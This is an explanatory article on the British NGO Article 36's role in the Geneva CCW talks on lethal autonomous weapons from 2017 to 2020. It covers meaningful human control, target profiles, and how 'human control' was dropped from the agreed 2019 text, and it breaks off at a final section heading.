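# Article 36 at the Geneva talks on lethal autonomous weapons, 2017–2020

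## What were the Geneva talks, and who was Article 36?

An autonomous weapon, in the broad sense used here, applies force when its sensors match a target, without a person setting the time and place. States have discussed such weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). They first held three informal meetings of experts (Human Rights Watch, 2018). In November 2017 the talks moved to a formal body, the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE). Article 36, a small British non-governmental organisation, took part as an observer. It brought the phrase "meaningful human control", which some delegations adopted and others resisted. The group is still working on a draft text for a new instrument, which Bonnie Docherty commented on in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group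 of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

### The convention and the consensus rule

The CCW is a framework treaty that contains only general provisions. Bans and restrictions on particular weapons are set out in its protocols, and states can add protocols as new weapons appear. According to UN Geneva's *CCW Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2019), 125 states had joined. These states, the High Contracting Parties, meet every year and hold a larger review conference about every five years. Mary Wareham coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that Article 36 helped to found. In *Report on Activities*, Wareham (2017) cited the 1995 protocol that pre-emptively banned blinding lasers as a precedent and called for a protocol on autonomous weapons to be negotiated by the end of 2019.

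The review conference of December 2016 created the group of governmental experts (GGE). Bruun's *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, quotes the group's mandate to "explore and agree on possible recommendations". Despite the word "experts", any member state could send a delegation, and 86 countries came to the first session. The group could not make law. It reported to the yearly meeting of the High Contracting Parties, who decided whether the talks would continue and with what mandate.

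Consensus means that a text passes only if no state objects. The group's 2018 mandate from the High Contracting Parties, reproduced in the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), required it to do its work and adopt its report by consensus. The convention's own conferences seem to follow the rule more out of habit. The United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) contain no voting threshold and merely refer to Article 8 of the convention. But a statement in the United Nations papers for the Second Review Conference affirmed that the parties had proceeded by consensus and had never taken a decision by vote. A single state could therefore block the group's report, and could also block its next mandate at the yearly meeting.

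### What an observer could do

The GGE worked under rules of procedure that the 2016 review conference had adopted. Under the 2006 draft, an earlier set of rules for the same kind of conference, non-governmental organisations may attend public meetings at their own expense, receive documents on request, and make written contributions available on matters in which they have special competence. They may speak in plenary if the presiding officer invites them and the meeting approves, but they take no part in decisions. Plenary meetings are public unless the body decides otherwise, "for instance for the negotiation of proposals", and working groups generally meet in private.

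Under these terms, Article 36 made statements, circulated papers and appeared at side events, which are briefings that organisations and delegations hold alongside a session. It could not block a report or adopt any part of one. Even the right to attend depended on the states' goodwill. Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, reported that in November 2024 Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure for the yearly meeting unless the other states accepted restrictions on observers, so the meeting went ahead only informally.

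Judging by their covers and the official lists, Article 36's papers were its own publications, not official working papers. Article 36 labelled *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) a discussion paper for the GGE, used the same label for *Target profiles* (Moyes, 2019), and called *Targeting people* (Brehm, 2019) a policy note. Wareham wrote in the report on the November 2017 meetings that only states could submit CCW working papers. That is slightly too strict, because *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), has an official working-paper number. But the rules give the ICRC a standing that ordinary campaign groups lack. The seven working papers on the 2020 list kept by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, all came from states or the chair. Delegates could read Article 36's proposals, but the proposals had no formal status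 in the talks unless a state took them up.

### Sessions and chairs

The group was due to hold its first session in April 2017, but the session was postponed to August and then to November because members had not paid their dues. Brazil, which owed most of the debt, had paid nothing since 2010.

| Session | Chair |
|---|---|
| 13–17 November 2017 | Amandeep Singh Gill (India) |
| 9–13 April 2018 | Amandeep Singh Gill |
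| 27–31 August 2018 | Amandeep Singh Gill |
| 25–29 March 2019 | Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski (North Macedonia) |
| 20–21 August 2019 | Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski |
| 21–25 September 2020 | Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski |

That makes 27 scheduled days in four years.

The year in the last row, 2020, began under another chair, Ambassador Janis Karklins of Latvia. When the pandemic ruled out the June meeting, Karklins asked states for written commentaries on the guiding principles, a list of agreed points that the group had adopted in 2019. Gjorgjinski replaced him before the September session, according to Bruun. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2020) lists a "Letter from the new Chair" dated 27 August, and its *Statements from the 2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2020) records Gjorgjinski opening the session as chair and Karklins presenting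 a paper two days later as former chair. The session was held partly in person and partly online. Human Rights Watch (2021) counted only 56 of the 125 member states taking part, and Russia stayed away. A second session, due in November, did not take place.

### The organisation and its name

The organisation Article 36 took its name from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. Delegates in Geneva often mention this provision, which obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Diplomats call this check an "Article 36 review", but "weapon review" avoids confusion with the organisation. Article 36 describes its purpose as promoting public scrutiny over the development and use of weapons.

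Article 36 did not think national reviews were enough. In its *Opening statement on autonomous weapons to CCW expert meeting, April 2016* (2016), Thomas Nash argued that states had created the CCW partly because they realised that national reviews would leave some problems unsolved and they would need a forum for banning or restricting weapons together. In 2017 the organisation nonetheless proposed strengthening reviews as one way to carry out a future agreement.

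Three people spoke for Article 36 in the GGE years. Richard Moyes, its managing partner, presented the 2017 discussion paper at a Campaign side event on the first day of the first session. He also addressed the group on 26 March 2019, in the debate on the human element (Article 36, 2019). Maya Brehm, an adviser, delivered *Drawing a line* (Article 36, 2018) on 11 April 2018. Elizabeth Minor gave the statement in *Building towards a common solution* (Article 36, 2020) by remote link from London on 25 September 2020. She was twelfth on that day's list of speakers, ahead of the United Kingdom and the United States.

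Article 36 belonged to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition launched in April 2013 that demanded a ban on the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. Five years later, the coalition had grown to more than 60 organisations, according to Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018). Its delegation list for the 2016 review conference, *Campaign Delegation* (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2016), includes roughly 30 campaigners, four of them from Article 36. Article 36 supported the Campaign's aim, but it first asked what human control a lawful attack requires, and wanted to prohibit the systems that could not provide it.

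### "Meaningful human control"

Moyes set out the reasoning in Article 36's *Key elements of meaningful human control* (2016), a background paper for the last of the informal meetings. Article 36 had coined the full expression, "meaningful human control over individual attacks", and Moyes derived it from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer prompts it, without really knowing what is going on, does not exercise control in a substantive sense. He concluded that some human control is necessary and that it must be substantive, a threshold marked by the word "meaningful".

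The second half of the expression, "over individual attacks", comes from international humanitarian law, which governs how armed conflict is fought. Its rules apply to people. Additional Protocol I requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to verify the target, assess the military advantage in the circumstances at the time, and cancel or suspend the attack if necessary. Somebody therefore has to make a legal judgement about each attack. Moyes feared that autonomy would broaden what counts as one attack. If a commander could treat a weapon's search of a whole region over several weeks as a single attack, one judgement at the start would cover many strikes that nobody had assessed. The legal rules would still exist but would protect civilians less.

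This argument does not depend on how well machines perform, so it would still apply if sensors or software improved. Moyes granted, though, that one attack may already involve several strikes on several objects, and he did not claim that existing law straightforwardly imposes a narrow limit. The law needs some boundary in space and time, and it was for states to work out where that boundary lies.

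To give them something to work with, he proposed four elements of control:

1. Predictable, reliable and transparent technology. The system responds in expected ways, is not prone to failure, avoids harmful outcomes when it does fail, and is intelligible to the people who use it.
2. Accurate information for the user about what the attack is meant to achieve, how the technology works and where it will operate. A commander has to know which objects the system will treat as targets, what kind of force it will apply and whether civilians are nearby. Size and duration matter a good deal here. In surroundings of equal complexity, a larger area or a longer period of independent operation makes the result less predictable and so reduces control. A large area of sea may still be easier to understand than a small area of land.
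3. Timely human judgement and action, with the potential for timely intervention. Information goes stale, and a commander's intentions change, so a system that operates for a long time may need some means of stopping it.
4. Accountability to a certain standard, for the commander and also for the wider system that produces and maintains the technology and supplies the information.

Moyes did not fix how much a commander must know about the surroundings or how long a weapon may run unattended, and he acknowledged that his list gave no immediate answer on how much control is sufficient. He left the phrase "meaningful human control" open on purpose. Autonomous weapons were varied and often hypothetical, which made them a poor starting point for a definition, but states with quite different expectations of the technology could all discuss what they wanted people to keep doing. He used "meaningful"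 as a placeholder to show that the necessary form of control still needed defining.

Critics called the word "meaningful" vague. Moyes replied that "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" or "necessary" would be equally vague until states defined them, and that arguing over the adjective should not delay that work. He preferred "meaningful" because it was general, rested on a principle and suggested human meaning rather than something administrative or technical.

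The choice of adjective mattered more than this reply suggests. According to Acheson (2017), in *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?*, the United States favoured "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" in the November 2017 debate. It argued that no fixed level suited every weapon. Its wording also left the required level undefined, but in the American view there was no common minimum to define.

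Openness also let states mean different things by the same words. The Netherlands argued that autonomous weapons needed no ban as long as people kept meaningful control "on the wider loop", roughly the whole process around the weapon. Brazil answered that this might help establish who was responsible, but that compliance with the law depended on control in the "inner loop". Brehm raised a similar ambiguity in April 2018, when she asked delegations whether a person makes the "ultimate decision" on the use of force by switching on a weapon without knowing where, when and what it may strike.

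### The camps in 2017

Nearly every state that spoke at the first session accepted some form of human control, but they disagreed about how to act on it. By the end of the week 22 states wanted a ban, including only one European state, the Holy See, and the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of more than 100 states, called for new international law. France and Germany thought a ban premature. They proposed a non-binding political declaration, a code of conduct and a body of technical experts, and the European Union, Belgium, Spain and Switzerland supported their approach. Israel, Russia, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States opposed a ban. The United Kingdom thought it was too early for one because nobody had yet defined the weapons, and Israel thought it was too early to define them. Both countries, along with the United States, Finland and Sweden, argued for national weapon reviews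 under existing law, and the United States also rejected a political declaration. China's position is unclear. Acheson counted it among the supporters of a ban on the Wednesday, but Wareham left it off the list of 22 and recorded it on the Thursday as opposing any action at that stage.

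## What rules did Article 36 propose, and how would they work?

In November 2017 some delegations wanted a new legal duty to keep human control, while others trusted national weapon reviews under existing law. Delegations treated these as competing ideas, but Article 36 proposed combining them in its discussion paper for the first session. Reviewers apply existing rules, so they have no specific ground for asking about human control unless one of those rules requires it. A general duty of human control also achieves little until somebody applies it to a particular missile or drone. Article 36 therefore wanted states to adopt the duty, prohibit the use of systems that do not meet it, and agree on guidance for reviewers.

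The guidance turned the four elements of meaningful human control into test questions. They included these:

- Which military objects will trigger the weapon, and which other objects or people will?
- How have the developers tested this, and what could make the weapon less reliable in other surroundings?
- Can a commander limit the area and period of operation enough to judge what each strike is likely to do?
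- Are the physical effects of the warhead acceptable when nobody knows exactly where it will go off?
- What does the weapon report back while it is running, and is that enough for the commander to decide whether to let it continue?

The answers affect one another. A weapon that reacts to a broad class of objects may need a smaller area and a shorter running time than one that reacts to a narrow class. Reviewers would also have to look at the whole configuration. If the owner of an armed drone that normally has a human operator connects it to a computer that issues targeting instructions, the drone would need a new review even though the aircraft is the same.

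None of these questions has a set threshold for passing, as Article 36 admitted, so two national teams could reach different verdicts on the same weapon. According to *Convergence*, a survey of European positions (Kayser and Beck, 2019), Austria criticised existing reviews on similar grounds at the March 2019 session. It said that the reviews provide no clear legal standard and that states would judge differently without a specific international norm. The open-ended duty of 2017 would have reduced that problem only somewhat. In 2019 Article 36 was more specific and named kinds of weapon that states should ban outright.

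### Definitions as a political choice

The 2017 paper also addressed the dispute over how to define "lethal autonomous weapons systems". The CCW had coined the term for its own agenda, so Article 36 thought it had no correct meaning for experts to discover. Some delegations used it for a broad category that included both acceptable and unacceptable weapons, while others used it only for the unacceptable ones. States could draw the line between lawful and unlawful weapons in the same place under either usage.

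The choice still mattered because it shaped the debate over that line. The broad meaning let delegates ask critical questions about weapons already in service, while the narrow one made it easier to demand a ban on everything the term covered. Some states mixed the two, using the term for the whole subject while insisting that such weapons did not yet exist. In their 2017 paper, France and Germany applied it to "fully autonomous" weapons but then suggested that people might still keep sufficient control over them. Article 36 called this confusing, with some justification.

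### Target profiles

A target profile is the set of sensor conditions under which a weapon will apply force. The 2017 paper used the term in passing, and Moyes built his statement of 26 March 2019 around it. In the version Article 36 published, he credited the term to "one delegation" that had spoken earlier, probably Austria. In a statement for the same session, Austria (2019) called target profiles "critical", said that operators must understand them, and rejected self-learning systems that change them. Article 36 had used the term in print first, but it is unclear who learned it from whom.

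Moyes developed the idea in *Target profiles*, the August 2019 discussion paper. The weapons at issue, Article 36 argued there, all work in the same three steps:

1. A sensor produces data about the surroundings.
2. A machine compares the data with the target profile.
3. If they match, and any other conditions hold, the weapon applies force.

No person evaluates the data between the first step and the last. The sequence can take place inside one missile or across several machines, and it can be very simple.

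Moyes contrasted this with guns, artillery shells and ordinary aircraft bombs, whose users apply force to a "where and when". A person decides that a target is at a certain place at a certain time and fires at it, even if the intelligence is bad or a computer helps with the aiming. Users of mines, some guided missiles and missile-defence systems apply force to a "what". They choose a type of thing, and the sensor determines where and when the strike occurs. Some homing missiles fall in between, because a person picks out a particular radar signal and the missile follows it.

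Landmines show how crude a profile can be. A typical anti-personnel mine has a spring that sets off the explosive when something heavier than about 10 kg presses on it. Treaties define such a mine as one designed to explode at the presence, proximity or contact of a person, but the spring responds only to weight, so an enemy soldier, a farmer, a large dog and a truck all fit the profile. An anti-vehicle mine needs more pressure, commonly about 150 kg, so fewer things fit. But researchers at Loughborough University found in 2001 that a skipping child can exert more than that.

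States had already argued about profiles, without using the word, in the negotiations on the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty and in later CCW talks. They worried about anti-vehicle mines with fuzes so sensitive that a person might set them off. Article 36 saw this as a useful precedent because it meant that states could regulate the conditions that trigger a weapon as well as the physical object.

### An example with numbers

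Article 36 gave the example of a weapon that reacts to the heat of vehicle engines. The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that 4 military and 16 civilian vehicles are in the area, all with warm engines, and that the weapon is equally likely to strike any of them. One strike then hits a civilian vehicle with a probability of 16/20, or 80%. If the weapon strikes three different vehicles, the probability that all three are military is

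4/20 × 3/19 × 2/18 ≈ 0.35%.

On average, 2.4 of the three strikes would hit civilian vehicles, because the weapon's target profile is "warm engine" while the commander means to attack an "enemy vehicle". A more reliable heat sensor would not help, since every vehicle the weapon hits does have a warm engine. The commander must know about this mismatch to manage it. Moyes warned against testing such a weapon on armoured vehicles alone and then telling commanders that it targets armoured vehicles.

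Area matters because it determines what else can match the profile. If the commander can confine the weapon to a stretch of road with the 4 military vehicles and just 1 civilian one, the risk of hitting the civilian vehicle with a single strike falls to 20%. Three strikes on that stretch would still carry a 60% risk, so the number of strikes needs its own limit. Duration matters because the count goes out of date. An hour later the military vehicles may have left, and any strike would hit a civilian. A large warhead adds to all these risks because it also harms people near the vehicle.

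Some participants in the talks hoped for a technical remedy, such as a weapon that holds its fire when it detects an ambulance. Moyes was sceptical. The law presumes that people and objects are civilian unless there is evidence otherwise, but this weapon would spare only what it recognised, and it might not recognise an ambulance with dirty markings. Commanders might also feel free to use it in more places. He proposed that they assess the danger to civilians as if the safeguard did not exist. He was less concerned about a ship's missile defence that stops firing when an aircraft crosses its path, provided that the crew supervised it at least as closely as they would without this feature.

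### The structure of November 2019

Three months later Moyes reduced the long list of possible rules to a short policy note, *Autonomy in weapons systems* (2019). In it, Article 36 proposed a legally binding instrument designed to cover every autonomous weapon in the broad sense, however simple.

Within that scope, states would ban weapons that use sensors to identify people as targets, and systems too complex for anybody to control meaningfully. Article 36 named two candidates for the second ban: systems whose profiles come from machine learning in a way that keeps commanders from knowing what actually triggers them, and systems whose profiles change after activation without human approval. All other weapons in the category would remain lawful, but their users would have to understand the profile and what else might match it, and limit the area and duration of use so that their legal judgements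 applied to real circumstances. In the note, Article 36 also asked states whether users should set the number of strikes in an attack and make their judgement close to the time of use.

Applied to a few cases, the structure gives these results:

| Weapon | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Ship's defence that fires at incoming missiles by radar signature | Lawful, with duties on its users |
| Engine-heat weapon with a fixed, well-understood profile | Lawful, with duties; Article 36 suggested barring its use where civilian and military vehicles mix |
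| Gun that fires when a camera detects a human shape | Banned |
| Weapon that revises its own target profile in flight | Banned |

The August paper had included weaker fallback rules, one of which would have allowed weapons aimed at people if forces had effectively excluded civilians from the area. The November note dropped that option and backed a complete ban. The following year, Human Rights Watch (2020) proposed to the group a similar combination of a general duty of meaningful human control, prohibitions (including one on weapons that use target profiles to target humans), and positive obligations.

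### Why ban the targeting of people?

Brehm made the case in *Targeting people*, also from November 2019. She began with the danger of attacking the wrong person. International humanitarian law protects civilians except while they take a direct part in hostilities, and it protects soldiers who are wounded or have surrendered. Sensors do not detect these categories. They may detect a firearm, but carrying one does not by itself make a person a lawful target, and Article 36 doubted that adding data on clothing, gestures or height would be enough to establish whether someone is one.

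Brehm answered two replies to the argument from error. The first is that everybody could be cleared out of the area beforehand. She feared that anyone who remained would have to prove that they were not a target, although the law puts the burden on the attacker. Medical staff might need machine-readable markings, and staff without them might lose protection in practice. The second reply is that better technology will eventually tell soldiers from civilians. Brehm objected that this treats legal and moral judgement as a calculation, when terms such as "direct participation in hostilities" need interpreting afresh in each situation.

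Brehm's deeper objection was to how the decision to kill is made, even when the weapon hits a lawful target. She argued that anyone who decides to kill should have reasons that relate to the person and the circumstances, and be able to give them afterwards. A commander who activates a profile has no reasons specific to the person who later matches it. The law also leaves commanders free to spare a lawful target, and a weapon that fires on every match removes that choice. Brehm added that profiles may be biased, for example against civilian men of "military age", and that reducing people to sensor data offends human dignity.

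This argument does not depend on error rates, so it would still apply if sensors improved. But it seems to cover more weapons than the ban does. A weapon that detects tanks also kills the crews inside, who are reduced to data as much as the infantry alongside. Moyes based the distinction on what the sensors look for, and said that opposing profiles of people was different from opposing all harm to people. Brehm conceded that many of her objections also applied to weapons aimed at objects, but thought that such weapons might be justifiable in limited circumstances "yet to be defined". The argument therefore does not fully explain why the ban covers only weapons that target people. Past practice supports the ban better, since states have often made special rules for weapons used against people, including exploding bullets, blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines.

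Brehm also warned against stopping there. A German army position paper of October 2019 suggested that a ban on certain lethal anti-personnel systems would be enough. Such a ban would not cover weapons aimed mainly at vehicles or buildings, or weapons meant to injure without killing. In the chair's summary for the Group of Governmental Experts (2019), Gjorgjinski reported that delegations held a range of views on whether distinguishing anti-personnel from anti-materiel weapons was useful.

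### Is existing law enough?

The United States gave the fullest argument that existing humanitarian law is adequate. Its paper *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019) calls that law a "comprehensive framework" and works through three cases. In the first, an operator identifies an enemy air-defence system and fires a missile that homes in on it. In the second, a radar locates the source of incoming shells and a person decides whether to fire back. The third and hardest case is a weapon that strikes targets its user did not know about when activating it, such as a system that shoots down incoming rockets, or anti-tank mines laid in a mountain pass. The paper argues that even this can be lawful if the weapon is reliable, the expected civilian harm is not excessive, and the user takes feasible precautions such as warnings, monitoring and self-destruct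 mechanisms. An autonomous weapon might be more discriminating than a minefield, in which case using it might itself be a precaution that the law favours.

Much of this is compatible with Article 36's structure, which would also permit missile defences. Existing law also handles the engine-heat example fairly well, because a commander who knew the numbers could hardly justify firing among 16 civilian vehicles, and Article 36 suggested that the weapon might count as indiscriminate there. The two sides disagreed mainly over cases where the law gives no clear answer. The Americans held that activating a weapon might not in itself be an "attack", and they set no general limit on area or duration. Article 36 wanted such limits so that a single judgement could not cover an open-ended series of strikes.

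Article 36 and the United States also differed over opaque software. The United States judged a system by how accurately and consistently it works and how often it mistakes civilian objects for military ones. Article 36 wanted commanders to know what causes the mistakes, because a machine-learned profile may match objects that look nothing like the target to a human eye. A low error rate in trials is reassuring only if the battlefield resembles the trials. Still, Article 36's demand is severe, and it could rule out much neural-network image recognition even where that outperforms a simpler sensor.

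Article 36 put a list of questions to all the states that considered existing law sufficient. It asked whether a target profile may change after activation, whether a weapon may sort people by perceived race, gender or age, and whether a commander may use a weapon without knowing what besides the intended target could trigger it. Moyes reasoned that if the law already settled these matters, those states should be able to say how, and their answers should agree.

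The Netherlands reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. In 2017 it described meaningful human control as a standard that already derives from existing law and practice, so a new rule was unnecessary. At the March 2019 session the Netherlands (2019) said that "the existing legal framework suffices" and that meaningful human control should play an important role in weapon reviews. It had thus adopted the review from Article 36's 2017 proposal, but not the new duty. Article 36 replied that states should write the principle down, because an implicit principle becomes fragile when technology stretches the meaning of words such as "attack".

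Estonia's statement at the same session supports that reply. Kayser and Beck quote Estonia as saying that human control does not arise from "any discrete rule of international law" and is a practical means of complying with the law. The Netherlands and Estonia both thought existing law adequate, but the Netherlands derived a standard of control from it, while Estonia found no separate rule there. The Dutch government (2022) said it had long been among the states that wanted existing law clarified but were not yet willing to accept a ban or positive obligations. By 2024, however, the Netherlands wanted a legally binding instrument to prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international law, and further regulation of the others.

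### Only futuristic weapons?

Germany wanted a ban, but on a much narrower category. Its March 2019 definition covered systems that assess a changing situation "without reference to a set of pre-defined goals" and then decide how to proceed. That November, the German Federal Foreign Office (2019) described the aim as a worldwide ban on "fully autonomous lethal weapons systems". China's criteria were narrower still and would have excluded any weapon that could be switched off. In April 2018, according to Reaching Critical Will, China wanted any definition to include lethality, total autonomy, the impossibility of termination, indiscriminate effect and the capacity to evolve.

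Moyes restated the German definition in his own terms. A weapon that sets its own goals is presumably one that defines its own target profiles, and Article 36 already wanted to ban weapons whose profiles change during use. He could therefore accept Germany's concern as the basis for one prohibition without limiting the whole instrument to it. Switzerland had similarly argued in August 2018 that a weapon could be simple and "unintelligent" in design but highly autonomous in selecting and attacking targets.

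The narrow definition had a practical advantage. Moyes recognised that some states feared a wide one would cover weapons they already owned, which mattered because the talks ran by consensus. He tried to reassure them by proposing only duties, not a ban, for most of the category. His substantive case against Germany's boundary is strong. The engine-heat weapon has a fixed profile and sets no goals of its own, so the German definition excludes it, even though one strike in the example would have a four-in-five chance of hitting a civilian vehicle.

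## How did "human control" give way to "human-machine interaction" by 2019?

Every rule Article 36 proposed depended on some minimum of human control, so it mattered whether all states would agree to a text containing the phrase "human control". Delegations used the phrase constantly in debate but chose other words for conclusions that needed everyone's consent. The group's 2018 report already reflected this change, and in August 2019 a few states blocked an attempt to reverse it.

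### "Able to" or "must"?

By April 2018 some delegations were saying that a human should take the "ultimate" or "final" decision on the use of force. On 11 April Brehm, speaking for Article 36, asked them what they meant and described two extremes. At one extreme, a person blindly switches a weapon on. At the other, the person knows which people or objects the weapon will hit and where they are at the time of the strike.

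Most real cases fall in between. A commander who confines a weapon that targets engine heat to one stretch of road for an hour knows roughly where and when it will strike, but not which vehicle it will hit. Under the strict reading, nobody has made the ultimate decision, while under the loose one the commander plainly has. Article 36's standard was also intermediate, since the group asked commanders to understand only the likely time and place of a strike.

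Brehm also objected to the wording that humans "should continue to be able to make ultimate decisions", which she pointed out is very different from requiring them to make those decisions. A weapon with an override button satisfies that wording even if nobody watches the screen.

Delegations did not settle either question that year. In the summary annexed to the United Nations report of 2018, Gill recorded a view that forces must keep communication links with a weapon to "allow humans to take ultimate decisions". "Allow" is the weaker verb, and "ultimate" was still undefined. But the same paragraph also includes the view that humans need to take concrete decisions about the "when and where" of force, which is much closer to what Article 36 wanted.

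### The human role in the 2018 report

Gill organised the debate around a diagram known as the "sunrise slide", which divided a weapon's life into stages at which people deal with it. The group listed six:

- political direction before development (numbered 0)
- research and development (1)
- testing, evaluation and certification (2)
- deployment, training, command and control (3)
- use and abort (4)
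- assessment after use (5)

Some delegations liked this approach because they doubted that any single notion, such as a "human in the loop", could describe everything people do with a weapon. They argued that spreading control over several stages did not dilute responsibility, since accountability applied at every stage.

Article 36 had welcomed the recognition that control begins in development, for example with programming constraints, but Brehm had added that human control cannot be fully encoded into a machine. The slide did not weight the stages, so a state could do most of its controlling in the laboratory and very little during an attack, and still point to human involvement throughout. The group's conclusions were weak on control during an attack. They stated that human responsibility for the use of force "must be retained", but only that it "could extend" to intervening in a weapon's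 operation, as far as possible or feasible.

The ten "possible guiding principles" in the same report do not contain the phrase "human control", though two of them concern the human role. Principle (b) requires states to retain human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Principle (c), which became (d) a year later, calls for accountability through "a responsible chain of human command and control". The other eight cover the application of humanitarian law, weapon reviews, security against hacking and theft, risk assessment, the technology's possible benefits for legal compliance, a warning against treating machines as persons, peaceful uses, and the suitability of the CCW. The group affirmed all ten "without prejudice to the result of future discussions".

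"Human control" appeared in the group's list of policy options as part of some delegations' proposals. One proposal was for a mandate to negotiate a treaty that would ensure human control over the critical functions of selecting and attacking targets. Another was for a political declaration affirming the necessity of human control. Gill went further in his own summary, writing that delegations "generally viewed human control as core concept", though he noted that some saw difficulties with it.

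"Human-machine interaction" was already part of the official vocabulary. It appeared in the title of the 2018 agenda item on the human element, and France and the United States used it in the titles of their working papers that August.

### The drafts of 2019

The group had only seven days of formal meetings in 2019, so Gjorgjinski held informal consultations between sessions. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2019 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists versions of his draft conclusions and recommendations from May, 19 June, and 9, 19 and 21 August.

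The United Nations' *Chair's summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019) explains how the Chair drafted the early versions of the proposed conclusions. In May he arranged them as sub-points under the existing principles. In June he suggested that some of them might become new principles.

At the consultation on 28 June, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2019) announced that it would comment only on the recommendations, because it feared that states could use weak measures such as further principles to justify continued investment in autonomous weapons. Its main complaint was that Gjorgjinski had written "normative instrument" where it wanted "legally binding instrument". This position was consistent, but it meant that the Campaign did not comment on the conclusions, where the new principle would appear.

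Seven weeks later the Campaign was worried about vocabulary too. Responding to the draft of 9 August, Wareham warned in Human Rights Watch's *Statement to the CCW Consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2019) that "human control" was gradually giving way in the talks to "human judgment", "human element", "human machine interaction" and "human responsibility". She thought "human control" was stronger because it covers both judgement and action. On 19 August Peter Asaro of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a Campaign member, told the chair that the current draft did not mention human control, according to ICRAC's published statement (2019).

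According to *This cannot be kicked down the road any further* (Acheson, 2019), Gjorgjinski circulated a new version that evening that restored the phrase, with the group to spend part of the next two years reaching common understandings of human control. Wareham welcomed the new reference the next day in Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Options for the Way Forward* (2019), and located it in paragraph 24(d), among the recommendations. The reference made human control a subject for study and did not require anyone to exercise it, but it was still removed within two days.

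### The session of 20–21 August

Russia had stayed away from the informal consultations, and on the first morning it spoke before any other delegation. Russia's main intervention lasted 27 minutes and 28 seconds, according to the meeting log, United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts of the High Contracting Parties to the CCW* (2019). Chile, the next longest speaker, took under 11 minutes.

According to Acheson, who followed the session for the campaigning group Reaching Critical Will, Russia asked for these changes:

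- deletion of all references to human control, ethics and morality
- deletion of references to any international law other than humanitarian law
- a focus on specific weapon systems instead of "emerging technologies", the subject named in the group's mandate

Acheson also listed Australia, China, Israel, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States among the states trying to weaken the draft. The American delegation also objected to the phrase "normative and operational frameworks", which it took to mean a treaty. Gjorgjinski had chosen that phrase because delegations could read it in different ways.

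The dispute over human control peaked on the second day. *While a few countries control the CCW, we risk losing control* (Acheson, 2019) lists the United States, France, Russia and the United Kingdom as the most vocal opponents of the term. They particularly did not want it in the new guiding principle, though they accepted "consideration of the human element" elsewhere in the report. Austria, Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, Ecuador and South Africa defended it. In the early hours of Thursday, the United States offered to discuss human control at future meetings, and Austria, Germany, Brazil and Chile replied that they now expected it to be a main subject in 2020. The group adopted its report, and the meeting closed at 03:08 on 22 August.

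Two of the opponents had used the term themselves. The United Kingdom had put "human control" in the title of its August 2018 working paper, and the French armed forces minister had said earlier in 2019 that France would not entrust life-or-death decisions to a machine that escaped "any form of human control". They may have been willing to use the phrase in their own texts but not in an agreed text that others could build a treaty on. Acheson's explanation was that these governments wanted to develop the weapons and were stalling.

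### How far campaigners' accounts hold up

Acheson wrote that the final report "does not refer to human control". This is true of the eleven principles, none of which contains the phrase. However, principle (d) still calls for "a responsible chain of human command and control", wording unchanged from 2018. This is a weaker idea than human control, since an officer can command a unit without controlling what one of its weapons strikes.

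Acheson wrote that human control was removed early from the draft and never reinserted, but it returned in paragraph 24(d). Acheson also accused Russia of deleting language on human control, ethics and morality that earlier sessions had agreed. The 2018 report did contain agreed language on ethics, but it recorded "human control" only as an element of some states' proposals. The states that wanted the term failed to win agreement on it in 2019, but they had not had that agreement before, so the loss was smaller than it looked to campaigners.

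The phrase does occur about ten times in the United Nations summary that Gjorgjinski published as an addendum to the report in November. He reported there that many delegations considered meaningful human control necessary for compliance with the law, but that they had not agreed on what it meant. The addendum also includes a sentence on gender and racial bias in algorithms, whose disappearance Acheson had also criticised. But Gjorgjinski wrote the addendum "from the Chair's point of view", so it did not commit the states. It does not name the delegations on either side, and Acheson is the main source for which governments objected in August.

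### The case for the broader wording

Some delegations gave reasons for avoiding "human control" that did not depend on wanting fewer restrictions. States interpreted the term differently, so agreeing on it might have hidden a disagreement. These delegations also observed that human-machine interaction can cause problems even when people have full control. For instance, a crew that must approve every launch may still shoot down the wrong aircraft because a display misleads them, and a rule about control alone would not address the display.

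Others questioned what control would mean in practice. Many weapons already in service cannot be supervised in real time, and every weapon reaches a point after which nobody can intervene. The appropriate level of control also varies with the surroundings, as the United States had argued since 2017.

These are fair objections to a crude rule, such as one requiring a person to supervise every weapon until impact, but Article 36 had not proposed such a rule. Its elements of control already allowed for different surroundings. The argument about misleading displays shows that control is not sufficient, but Article 36 had claimed only that it was necessary. A text could have mentioned both control and interaction. The objection about divergent meanings applies at least as strongly to "human-machine interaction", which covers everything from writing the software to pressing a button.

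### What principle (c) requires

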